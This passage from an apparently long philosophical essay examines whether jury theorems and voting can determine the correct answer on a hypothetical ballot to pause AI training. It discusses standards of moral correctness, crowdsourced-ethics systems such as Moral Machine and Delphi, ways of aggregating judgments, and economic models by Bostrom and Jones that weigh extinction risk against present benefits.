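If correctness is conventional or majoritarian, disagreement between countries is no longer surprising, because their norms and values differ. Representatives also seem well placed to be competent, because they spend much of their time discussing the community's norms and constantly see opinion polls on what most people want. Schamberger accepts this but objects that many representatives are not trying to vote for what the norms or the majority's values favour. Some vote for what they think is in the national interest, some follow their consciences, as certain constitutions require, and others vote with their party. Wolff's mixed-motivation problem thus arises in parliaments too. Schamberger concludes that we cannot expect representatives to be both competent and sincere by either standard.

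His conclusion depends on how often representatives vote as the community's norms recommend without trying to. He thinks that a representative who follows her conscience will rarely do so. But with only two options, even a coin toss would match the norms half the time, and her conscience was probably formed in the same community. Suppose that 30 percent of representatives try to follow the norms and succeed with probability 0.8, while the other 70 percent have different motives. Average competence is then above one half unless the second group matches the norms less than about 37 percent of the time. Different motives alone would not make the rate that low, but it could fall that far if, for example, AI companies had paid for many of their campaigns.

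Sincerity also causes less trouble than he suggests. The theorem's formal conditions concern whether people vote for the correct option, not why. Dietrich and Spiekermann, for instance, don't distinguish a person's vote from her sincere judgment in their model. We normally assume sincerity because it gives us reason to expect votes to reflect what voters know.

Party loyalty is a more serious problem, because members who follow their party don't vote independently. If three party leaders decide how everyone votes, and any two of the parties form a majority, a parliament of 600 is in effect a group of three voters.

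Schamberger's second objection is that these standards leave little room for criticism. If the community's norms condemn same-sex marriage, a conventionalist has to say that the community is correct to prohibit it, even if she would like to marry a woman herself. She can object to a law only if it fails to match the norms. A majoritarian can criticise slightly more, because a majority can misjudge what its own values favour. Schamberger overlooks this possibility when he treats the majoritarian standard as what the majority approves of, or what polls show it prefers.

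The limits that Goodin and Spiekermann place on tyrannical majorities would allow more criticism, but those limits need a justification. Limits based on the majority's values would not protect the minority, while limits based on independent moral facts would make the majoritarian standard depend on realism, at least for deciding when a majority is tyrannical.

### Does a referendum escape the dilemma?

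The majoritarian standard applies quite differently to the pause ballot, because the ballot is a direct vote. Representatives who want to meet the standard have to judge what is correct by other people's values. In a referendum, as Schamberger notes, each voter only has to be better than random at identifying what is correct from her own point of view. A voter who follows her conscience, or who votes for the common good as she understands it, is therefore doing what the standard requires. Most of the motives that cause trouble in a parliament become different ways for voters to judge what is correct from their own point of view.

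A referendum still leaves some difficulties. People may vote with a party whose position on AI has little to do with their own values. The two sides must also be about equally good at judging what their values favour, a condition Schamberger takes from List and Spiekermann.

Conventionalism does less well, because the question on the ballot is what should happen, not which norms prevail. A voter who rejects her community's norms will probably vote against them. But a norm prevails only if most people accept it, so voters who follow their own values will often support it without trying to. Suppose a pause is correct by the prevailing norm and by the values of 80 percent of voters, and everyone has competence 0.7. The pause then gets 62 percent of the vote on average, and almost certainly wins in a large electorate. If people are evenly divided about the risk, no norm prevails, and the conventionalist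 standard gives no correct answer.

A referendum changes very little for a realist, because ordinary voters, like representatives, may be prejudiced or misled. Schamberger adds that voters who follow local norms or the majority's wishes are not basing their votes on independent moral facts. A referendum therefore avoids most of the dilemma only for someone who accepts the majoritarian standard and the moral premise that the majority's values should prevail.

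Horn recommends going further and giving up the idea that elections track anything beyond what people want. He accepts jury theorems as mathematics, but he thinks the purpose of voting is self-government, and that being good for people does not make a policy right if most of them reject it. He cites the philosopher Everett Hall, who proposed that whatever a person freely chooses is good, and equally good no matter who chooses it. Hall openly called this an ethical postulate, so someone who follows Horn still relies on a claim about value, even though voters no longer have to discover one.

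Ronald Dworkin thought that counting preferences could show whether a town should build a sports centre or a road, but not whether a state should execute murderers. Horn discusses this distinction and resists it, but it suggests that counting preferences suits some choices better than others. The choice between faster economic growth and a quieter pace of change looks rather like Dworkin's first case. Whether voters may expose people in other countries, or children too young to vote, to a 2 percent risk of death looks much more like his second. The pause ballot contains both questions, and counting preferences seems a poor way to answer the question about risk.

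### Can anyone check moral competence?

Under every standard, the theorem supports the majority only if voters are competent. Competence is harder for a realist to test than for a conventionalist or majoritarian, who can partly test it by studying a community's norms, or by interviewing voters at length about what they value and comparing their answers with their votes.

Williams (2025), in *Does this democracy work?*, compares the problem with one that early chemists faced. They needed an accurate thermometer to know the temperature of water, but they needed to know the water's temperature to check the thermometer. Similarly, we need to know that a vote was reliable to know that a democratic decision was just, but we need to know which decisions are just to check that the vote was reliable. Williams argues that the voting procedure is just as hard to judge as particular decisions, though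 supporters of jury theorems often hope to avoid arguing about those decisions by examining the procedure instead.

One approach is to examine what goes into the vote. William Berger and Adam Sales estimate from survey data that American voters since 1980 have usually chosen the presidential candidate who was better for economic growth. Williams replies that the better candidate for growth need not be the better candidate overall, because other considerations may matter more. The same reply applies to AI. A survey showing that voters understand forecasts of extinction risk very well would not show whether they weigh that risk correctly against the benefits.

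Evidence of bad inputs is also inconclusive. Goodin and Spiekermann blame campaign lies for the result of the 2016 referendum on British membership of the European Union. Williams agrees that lies make a vote less reliable, other things being equal, but points out that we cannot tell whether they turned a correct result into an incorrect one unless we know which result was correct. The lies might even have cancelled out some other mistake.

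Another approach is to test voters on questions whose answers are clear, as chemists tested thermometers in boiling water. Estlund's list of primary bads, such as famine and genocide, is meant to supply such questions. Williams objects that people disagree about what belongs on the list, and that success in avoiding disasters would not show that voters do well on other questions, because their motive to avoid disasters is unusually strong. Extinction would surely belong on the list, but democracies have no useful record of avoiding it, because any electorate we can examine has survived, whether it judged the risks well or was lucky.

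Hannon is more optimistic in *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*. He thinks researchers can test a procedure without first agreeing on the answers to disputed political questions. One of his examples is a logic puzzle in which people have to work out which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. About 15 percent of people solve it alone, but as many as 80 percent solve it after discussing it in a group. He also cites research on small, randomly selected panels of citizens, who become better informed and better able to state the arguments on both sides. He argues that if discussion helps with questions that have agreed answers, it probably helps with other questions too.

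This is reasonable for the factual part of the pause ballot but less convincing for the moral part. When one member of a group solves the card puzzle, she can show the others why her answer is right. Nobody can show in a comparable way that a 2 percent risk is too high. Hannon admits that results from one area may not carry over to another, and Williams thinks it deeply controversial to infer that people are reliable about values because they are reliable about facts. Siscoe even doubts that better reasons make beliefs more likely to be true, since philosophers have not agreed on how the two are connected. The lack of agreement is a weak reason for pessimism, because the connection might exist anyway, but it does mean that a well-argued discussion doesn't by itself prove competence.

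Hannon also suggests asking whether a decision improved on the existing situation, which is often easier to judge than whether it was the best available. People who agree that growth is too slow can recognise an improvement even if they disagree about whether tax cuts or public spending would have worked better. The two sides of the pause ballot have no such agreement about the problem. After a five-year pause, one side could point to a lower risk and the other to patients who died waiting for a treatment. They might accept each other's figures and still disagree about whether things had got better.

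Williams prefers the method that chemists eventually used. They began with the feeling of hot and cold, built instruments that roughly agreed with it, and then used the instruments to correct both the feeling and each other. When they found that the boiling point of water was less stable than they had thought, they switched to the temperature of steam. People could similarly adjust their views about which decisions were just and which votes were reliable until the two were consistent. He warns that this is much harder in politics, where experts disagree about values and the public may not trust them. Leaving the moral part of the ballot to AI researchers or philosophers faces the same difficulty, since nobody has shown that they are reliable about it either.

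Consistency tests can reveal some mistakes without an answer key. Suppose pollsters describe the 2 percent gamble to voters in two wordings, and 30 percent of voters accept it in one wording and refuse it in the other. If the question has a right answer, each of those voters was wrong exactly once, so average competence across the two wordings is at most 0.85. But a voter can also be consistently wrong, so these tests can only set an upper limit on competence. To use a jury theorem, we need evidence that competence is above one half.

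## What builders of AI systems said their moral votes measured (2017 to 2026)

Nobody had such evidence in 2017, when computer scientists began building AI systems from the moral judgments of very large crowds. To test whether a system worked, they still had to decide what would count as a correct answer. The early projects tested for agreement with the crowd, which is much easier to measure than moral truth.

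### The Moral Machine

Moral Machine, a website from the MIT Media Lab, shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car must kill one group or another, such as its own passengers or some pedestrians crossing on a green light, and the visitor picks the outcome she prefers. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), the site had collected nearly 40 million data points by the time its creators published their results. They had set out to learn how people make such choices. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 of the choices, from 1,303,778 people, to build a system that could make them itself. It works in four steps:

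1. Describe each outcome *x* by 23 numbers, such as how many girls, female doctors or dogs would die.
2. Estimate a list of weights, $\beta$, for each voter from her choices. The model assumes that she prefers *x* to another outcome *z* with probability $\Phi(\beta\cdot x-\beta\cdot z)$. Here $\beta\cdot x$ is her score for *x*, and $\Phi$ turns a gap of 0 between two scores into a 50 percent chance and a gap of 1 into an 84 percent chance.
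3. Average the weights of all the voters.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, choose the outcome that scores highest on the average weights.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the outcome chosen in the last step would also be a winner under plurality voting, the Borda count and most other common rules. Riker's complaint that different rules pick different winners therefore does not apply, but only because the third step has already replaced the conflicting views of 1.3 million people with those of a single average voter.

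Averaging can also overrule a majority. Suppose that 60 percent of voters score outcome A one point above outcome B, while 40 percent score it three points below. According to the model, the larger group would choose A 84 percent of the time and the smaller group almost never, so A would narrowly win a vote with 50.5 percent. But A's average score is 0.6 points lower than B's, so the car would choose B. In this model, a wide gap means only that a voter chooses predictably, and the visitors to the website had nothing at stake. The result therefore lacks a reason a utilitarian might have to welcome it, which is that the smaller group had more at stake.

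Such cases seem to be rare. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the average voter chose the same outcome as a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2 percent of the time with two options, and 95.1 percent with ten. The shortcut therefore works, but this agreement doesn't show that the voters were right or that the individual models were accurate. Each model was based on only about 14 choices. In a simulation with 20 voters whose true weights were known, models based on 30 choices each found the correct winner 84.3 percent of the time.

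Noothigattu and colleagues justified the system by noting that philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without agreeing. They proposed to automate decisions "even in the absence of such ground-truth principles" by pooling people's opinions. That phrase could mean either that no true principles exist or that nobody has established them. The second reading fits the paper better, because the researchers hoped to add ground-truth principles to the system later. They also quoted a suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that a pooled system might be morally better than any individual, because people's idiosyncratic mistakes "are washed out in the aggregate".

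This is Condorcet's idea, and it requires a standard by which a person's moral judgment can be mistaken. It also applies only to mistakes that differ from person to person. If most visitors care too little about old people, the average voter will too.

Noothigattu and colleagues claimed only that their system could arguably make "credible" decisions. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) notes that they never directly equated credible decisions with ethical ones. It also argues that leaving race and ethnicity out of such a system is an ethical choice. Someone who wanted only to reproduce society's preferences would have little reason to leave them out.

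The difference matters most when other researchers use the survey to grade their own systems. As *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* points out, they are then using the survey data in place of moral facts. A system that found a better answer than the public's would get a lower grade for it.

The method needs less defence where the voters are entitled to decide. Some of the same researchers helped a Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, choose which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered up to 100 questions. If these people may run the charity as they see fit, the system only has to predict what they would decide, whereas nobody has given website visitors the same authority over who dies in a car crash.

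### Delphi's two readings

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to everyday life. They trained a language model, Delphi, on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments so that it could judge short descriptions of actions. Delphi labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It also labelled genocide as okay "if it creates jobs".

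Jiang and colleagues reported that Delphi was correct 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 82.8 percent for GPT-3, a leading model of the period, which they gave 30 examples to follow. "Correct" meant that at least two of three crowdworkers found the answer plausible. If it had meant "morally true", the crowdworkers' accuracy would have limited what the score could show. For example, if three independent raters were each right 80 percent of the time, their majority would be right about 90 percent of the time, so a system that always agreed with the majority would still be wrong about one time in ten.

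Jiang and colleagues called Delphi descriptive, meaning that it predicts people's moral judgments, such as whether they think abandoning babies is bad. They did not claim that it measured moral truth. They compared it to an opinion survey, whose organisers do not endorse the opinions they report.

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi against human rights as well as against crowd opinion. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make about 8,000 statements, such as "women have the right to equal pay". Delphi's output contradicted 1.3 percent of them, with the strongest bias against groups such as poor and homeless people. Jiang and colleagues counted each contradiction as an error, and collected more judgments to train a version that made about half as many. They acknowledged that this test was prescriptive. It measured the crowd's pooled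 opinion against a standard that the crowd had not set, and a jury theorem also requires such a standard.

Jiang and colleagues also said that Delphi does not presuppose objective moral truths. A realist can compare the crowd to people guessing how many marbles are in a jar, whose average guess may be closer to the truth than most individual guesses. An anti-realist can treat the pooled judgments as a first approximation of the raw material from which people construct morality. They took no position on which reading is better.

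Neither reading gives much reason to follow Delphi's answers as they stand. The marble comparison works only if people err in different directions, and Jiang and colleagues accepted that Delphi mainly reflects the moral outlook of the twenty-first-century United States, so the errors may be shared. On the anti-realist reading, people still have to revise popular judgments. Jiang and colleagues take their method for this from Rawls, who thought we should adjust our principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Many popular judgments might not survive this revision, and Delphi's accuracy score does not show which ones would.

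### Fair principles in place of true ones

A year before Delphi, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the main task is to find principles for AI that people with different moral outlooks could accept as fair. He argued that builders of AI should not look for moral truth, and called the problem "political not metaphysical", a phrase he took from Rawls.

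He gives two main reasons. The first is that, in practice, AI can follow only people's beliefs about value, not value itself. These beliefs may track moral facts, but following them could be sensible even if there are no such facts, because shared moral beliefs help people cooperate. The second is that even if somebody discovered the true moral theory, they could not prove it to everyone else, so building it into powerful AI would impose it on people who reasonably disagreed.

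Gabriel distinguishes finding such principles from adding up preferences. A simple total includes malicious preferences and those produced by deprivation, as when a person with few opportunities asks for little because she has learned to expect little. A shared principle must instead be one that people can endorse for their own reasons. For example, some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because such rights have reduced suffering. Gabriel sees voting mainly as a way for people to endorse principles after discussing them, which can make those principles legitimate.

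However, people who agree on principles may still vote differently on the pause ballot. Gabriel notes that rights against harm have wide support but give limited guidance, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. People could endorse both a right not to be put in danger, which seems to favour a pause, and a right to health care, which may count against one if continued training would bring cures sooner.

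Gabriel also can't rely on agreement alone. He wants the process for choosing principles to allow for widespread moral error, because past societies accepted serious injustices and ours may be doing the same. If nearly everyone can be wrong, there must be some standard other than what nearly everyone believes. That standard need not be realist, since it could be an idealised agreement like Cohen's.

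### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed an older objective for advanced AI called coherent extrapolated volition. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests that AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were, to the extent that our wishes would then agree. The AI would follow those wishes rather than people's present opinions.

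LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision, while giving him box B would respect his volition.

By this standard, a vote for a pause, like Fred's choice of a box, is inconclusive evidence of what voters would want if they understood the question better. As with other idealised standards, a jury theorem could apply to this vote even if there were no independent moral facts. We could check how good the evidence is only with an AI that reliably predicted humanity's extrapolated volition, and such an AI would make the vote unnecessary.

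Fred's case is easy because he knows he wants the diamond. A voter weighing a 2 percent risk of extinction against earlier cures may have no settled aim. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a mathematical game. Knowledge can change what people want as well as how they pursue it, and may not change everyone in the same direction. If better-informed people would still disagree about the pause, as Ann and Ben might, the ballot has no correct answer by this standard. Gabriel suggests that even extrapolated wishes may have to be combined by some method.

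### Choosing how to combine judgments

The usual method is to add up each option's benefits to everyone, which can look neutral. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared it with multiplying the benefits, which favours more equal outcomes. In one scenario, a proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $101 for two groups and by $1 for a third group of the same size. Another proposal cuts it by $51 for everyone. The unequal proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the equal one has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). When the two methods led to different choices, participants strongly preferred the option with the larger product as the "best compromise".

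In this scenario, a majority vote between those two proposals would choose the unequal one, because two of the three groups gain more from it. According to majoritarianism about correctness, that would be the right answer. The participants' preference counts against that view only if their intuitions are a good guide to fairness, or if a fair method is one that people accept. An experiment on how to combine judgments therefore raises the same question about correctness as the judgments do.

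It may seem safe to assume at least that a good method respects unanimity. Economists call this the weak Pareto principle: if everyone ranks one option above another, so should the group. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, a paper posted in June 2026, show that a broad class of methods can violate it. The methods combine the verdicts of ethical theories, not of individual voters. Each theory *t* gives an action *x* a score $t(x)$, and the total for the action is

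$$W(x)=\sum_t c_x(t)\,t(x)$$

The weight $c_x(t)$ starts as the share of people who endorse the theory. Szabo and Modgil then adjust it for each action, because circumstances can make a theory a poor guide to one action but not to another.

In Szabo and Modgil's example, a small robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a supply of insulin that many others may need. Sixty percent of people endorse act utilitarianism, which means judging each action by calculating its consequences. The other 40 percent endorse two-level utilitarianism, which means following rules such as "save lives" and calculating only when no rule applies. Saving the insulin scores higher under both theories. But the robot has little computing power, so Szabo and Modgil cut the weight of any verdict that depends on calculation to a tenth, then rescale the weights for each action so that they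 add up to 1.

| Action | Act utilitarianism (score × weight) | Two-level utilitarianism (score × weight) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the insulin | 1 × 0.60 | 4 × 0.40 | 2.20 |
| Save the patient | 0 × 0.13 | 3 × 0.87 | 2.61 |

The robot saves the patient, although both theories favour the insulin. With the original weights, the patient would have scored only 1.2.

Szabo and Modgil do not consider this a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. For example, women could have a higher admission rate than men in every department of a university but a lower rate overall, if women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The comparison does not clearly help their case, because the overall rate would mislead us about how the departments treated women. This suggests that we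 should trust the theories' separate verdicts instead. The adjustment also has an odd result. The robot's poor calculations are a reason to doubt the case for the insulin, but the insulin's total stays at 2.2 because both its weights fall by the same proportion and rescaling restores them.

The result does not affect a yes-or-no vote among people, since an option that every voter supports will win. It matters more for interpreting the weights. Szabo and Modgil treat a weight of 0.6 as the share of people who endorse a theory, but note that it can also express one person's confidence in the theory. These are very different quantities if a theory can be correct. Suppose one of two theories is correct, both seemed equally likely at first, and 100 people choose between them independently and split 60 to 40. By the odds formula for majority votes, we should be 98 percent confident in the more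 popular theory if each person has a 55 percent chance of choosing correctly, but only 2 percent confident if that chance is 45 percent. So a weight of 0.6 does not estimate how likely either camp is to be right, though it may be a fair way to divide influence between them.

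## Present benefits against extinction risk: which parts have a right answer (2003 to 2026)

On the pause ballot, a lot depends on the weight a voter gives to people who do not exist yet. A small model shows how much. Suppose that proceeding with AI brings people alive today a gain *B* if all goes well. With probability *x* it instead causes extinction, which costs them *L* and prevents future lives worth *F*. The voter gives those future lives a weight *w*. A weight of 0 means that their loss doesn't matter, and a weight of 1 means that it matters as much as an equal loss to people alive now. Proceeding is better than never proceeding if $(1-x)B > x(L+wF)$, which we can rearrange as

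$$x<\frac{B}{B+L+wF}$$

The right-hand side is the voter's limit, the highest risk she should accept. If *B* and *L* are both 1, the limit is 50 percent when *wF* is 0 and 1 percent when *wF* is 98. Two voters who both put the risk at 10 percent and differ only in *w* can therefore vote in opposite ways.

The vote alone doesn't reveal a voter's *w*. If *B* and *L* are both 1, she should refuse a 2 percent risk when *wF* is above 48. But she should also refuse it if she gives future people no weight and thinks the gain is worth less than 1/49 of what present people would lose.

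A pause also differs from never proceeding. If a pause lowers the risk of extinction by $\Delta$ and present people lose *C* from the delay in benefits, it is worthwhile when $\Delta > C/(B+L+wF)$. With *C* at 0.1, the pause has to lower the risk by more than 5 percentage points if *wF* is 0, and by more than 0.1 percentage points if *wF* is 98.

### If future lives count fully

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that *F* is enormous. He estimated that the stars in our local supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ human beings at a time, so that every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that lowering the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last for years or decades. Lowering the risk by one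 percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1 percent of a billion. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than one in 100 million.

This argument assumes that it is good to create additional happy people, and that their welfare adds up. Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which extinction is bad only for people who exist. They would each lose about 40 years of life on average, so extinction would be a very important concern but wouldn't outweigh everything else. If new technology might greatly extend their lives, they would also have a reason to develop it quickly. Someone with this view has to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

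### If only people alive today count

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) tried to work out that balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average. So *L* is 40, *B* is 1,360 and *w* is 0, which gives a limit of 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

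These figures give a year of life a thousand years from now the same weight as next year. If we use Bostrom's formulas but discount later years by 3 percent a year, the 97 percent limit falls to about 44 percent. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the limit rises to 72 percent. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. That coin flip corresponds to the small model with *B* and *L* at 1 and *w* at 0, so most people's real limit in that case is presumably below 50 percent.

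When he lets people choose the date, the question becomes how fast the risk would fall while they waited. Let $p_0$ be the risk today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, $m_0$ the present yearly death rate (1 in 40) and $m_1$ the rate after success (1 in 1,400). Without discounting, the best time to wait is

$$t^*=\frac1r\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or zero if this is negative. Each year of waiting costs a person about a 2.5 percent chance of dying first, so it has to remove roughly that much risk to be worthwhile. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, people should wait about nine years. If it starts at 20 percent, they should wait about eight months. If it is only 2 percent, they shouldn't wait at all unless safety work would cut it by about 70 percent a year.

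In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers can study a system that is nearly ready to deploy. The best course in these models is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. He stresses that the models do not by themselves support any policy, partly because a real pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful developers. Haggstrom, who reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A voter who gives much weight to future people can reject the 97 percent limit without finding an error in the calculation, because Bostrom deliberately left those people's interests out of it.

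### Richer lives and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk a society should accept for faster growth. His answer depends heavily on the curvature of utility, written *γ*, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If *γ* is above 1, welfare has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed.

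In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. When *γ* is 1, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive but has a one in three chance of killing everyone. When *γ* is 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk has reached 4 percent.

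His second model treats extinction as a single gamble and calculates the highest acceptable risk. It assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average.

| Curvature *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and lifespans double | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lifespans double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
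| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

A 2 percent risk for growth alone is acceptable if *γ* is 2 and slightly too high if it is 3. The same risk is easily acceptable in every case where AI doubles lifespans, because the ceiling limits the value of higher consumption but not of longer lives.

People's choices about risk and money provide evidence about curvature, but moral judgments also bear on it. Jones points out that if *γ* is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption, and he finds this "unappealing". This moral reaction to the result counts as a reason for choosing a different number.

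His totals include future people, so discounting the future less has a similar effect to raising *w*. Where AI brings infinite consumption but no health gains and *γ* is 2, less discounting lowers the limit from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If lifespans also double, it raises the limit from 30 to 91 percent. The small model does not produce this increase because it gives all the benefits to people alive today. If future people would live longer too, a higher *w* increases both the gain from AI and the loss from extinction.

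This need not contradict Bostrom's claim that anyone who counts future lives fully should put safety first, because Jones and Bostrom make different comparisons. Jones compares using AI with never using it, and without AI future people never get the longer lives. If a pause only delays AI, most of them still get the longer lives, provided humanity survives. Jones himself says it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered. The 91 percent figure is therefore a poor argument against a temporary pause.

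Other ballot questions depend less on *w*. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically assign to a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. In the paper's baseline case, the risk is 1 percent and spending could remove at most half of it. A society that gives future people no weight should then spend 15.8 percent of its income each year for ten years. If it also counts a future population as large as the present one, the figure rises to 29.5 percent.

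Voters who disagree about future people could therefore agree to spend much more on safety. Shulman and Thornley recommend that governments rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think already supports much more spending. They think a democracy can't base its policy on the value of the far future, because that argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. The right amount to spend still depends heavily on the facts. In a third of Jones's simulations that gave no weight to future people, the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

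### Facts and values in the model

| Input | Factual part | Moral part |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | How likely proceeding is to cause extinction | None |
| *B* | How much longer and richer present people's lives would be | How to compare longer lives with richer ones, and one person's gain with another's |
| *L* | How many years present people would lose | Whether a lost year counts equally at 20 and at 75 |
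| *F* | How many people could live later, and in what conditions | What makes their lives worth living |
| *w* | None | How much it matters if those lives never begin |

Only the first row is purely factual. *B* and *L* involve moral questions because the gains and losses fall on different people. Bostrom points out that old, sick or poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. A society that gives priority to people who are worse off should therefore accept more risk. But it should accept less risk on what he calls the "full cup" view, that living far beyond 70 adds little value, because the young then have the most to lose. He rejects this view, partly because of a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

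### Does the weight on future people have a correct value?

If moral realism is true, there may be a correct *w* that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It might be 0, as the person-affecting view implies, or 1, or something in between. Realism doesn't guarantee a precise number, but the ballot can have a correct answer without one. With *B* and *L* at 1 and a risk of 10 percent, pausing is correct if *wF* is above 8. If *F* is 98, any weight above about 0.08 is enough, so pausing is correct even if a realist can say only that *w* is between 0.2 and 1. If *F* is a million, any weight above eight millionths is enough. The larger the possible future, the more the answer depends on whether people who may never exist count at all.

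A constructivist derives *w* from an ideal procedure, so her answer depends on who takes part. If people behind a veil of ignorance know they are among those alive today, they lose nothing if later generations never exist, unless they care about those generations, so *w* will be low. If they might turn out to be anyone who could ever live, extinction would probably prevent their own existence, so they would give future lives full weight. With *B* and *L* at 1 and *F* at 98, the first group would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent if they cared only about themselves, and the second would accept up to 1 percent.

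The compromise of including only people who will exist whatever we decide leaves out nearly everyone in the future because, as Bostrom explains in a footnote, any choice with a large effect on the future also changes which people are later conceived. In Rawls's own version, the members all belong to one generation but do not know which one. That works for deciding how much each generation should save for the next, but not for deciding whether there will be a next one. In each case, whoever designs the procedure decides most of the question about *w* by choosing its members. A constructivist needs an independent reason for that choice before she can say that voters got *w* right or wrong.

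If correctness depends on each voter's own values, each voter has their own *w* and can be right or wrong about what their values imply. Bostrom gives the example of an old person who would personally gain from an early launch but prefers a later one for the sake of a grandchild. If everyone knew that the risk was 10 percent and voted correctly, a majority for pausing would show that most voters' limits are below 10 percent, but not whether they are at 9 percent or one in a million.

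Under majoritarianism about correctness, the right answer also depends on whether the community includes future people. If it does, they could vastly outnumber the living, and the pause ballot would include only a small and unusual minority. Present voters could try to vote on behalf of future people, but proxies make mistakes even about people they can talk to. In the study of hospital patients, the people who made decisions for them systematically underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time.

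On an expressivist account, choosing a weight *w* expresses how much concern to have for future people. A voter can still regard her choice as mistaken if she thinks more information or imagination would change it. An error theorist denies that any weight is morally correct. She can accept that there are facts about how much Ann cares about future people and which limit follows from that, but neither fact determines which weight a society ought to use.

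### How people judge extinction

On most of these accounts, it matters whether people's judgments about extinction would survive further thought. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a comparison devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Participants who chose the difference between the second and third judged extinction to be uniquely bad, as Parfit did.

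Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions. One group's version replaced humans with zebras, and another's replaced death with being unable to have children. The researchers reminded a third group that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and told a fourth that this future would be better than today in every way.

| Version | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants |
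|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Long future mentioned | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future described | 77% | 67% |

In the model, the smaller catastrophe is a loss of 0.8*L* if humanity would fully recover, while extinction is a loss of *L* + *wF*. Extinction is uniquely bad only if *wF* is above 0.6*L*. With *B* and *L* at 1, the three-quarters of unprompted British participants who disagreed that extinction is uniquely bad would have limits of at least 38 percent. Few of them would probably vote for such a gamble. They may value the benefits of AI much less than their lives, or their answers to an abstract comparison may be a poor guide to how they would vote.

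For a realist, the results are worrying whichever answer is correct. If Parfit was right, the competence of unprompted British participants was 0.23, and the majority in a large group of such voters would almost certainly be wrong. If he was wrong, their competence was 0.77, and a reminder about the future reduced it to 0.50. The last row is different because it describes a better future, and a participant with a fixed *w* could correctly change her answer when *F* rises.

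The reminder also matters if correctness depends on each voter's own values. Because the groups were random, at least 27 percent of British participants would presumably have answered differently with the reminder than without it. If their values were the same either way, and the reminder did not change what they assumed about recovery, at least one of their two answers would be wrong. Average competence across the two versions is then at most about 0.87. That is still high enough for a jury theorem, but a real campaign would give the same reminder, or none, to millions of voters, so their mistakes would not be independent.

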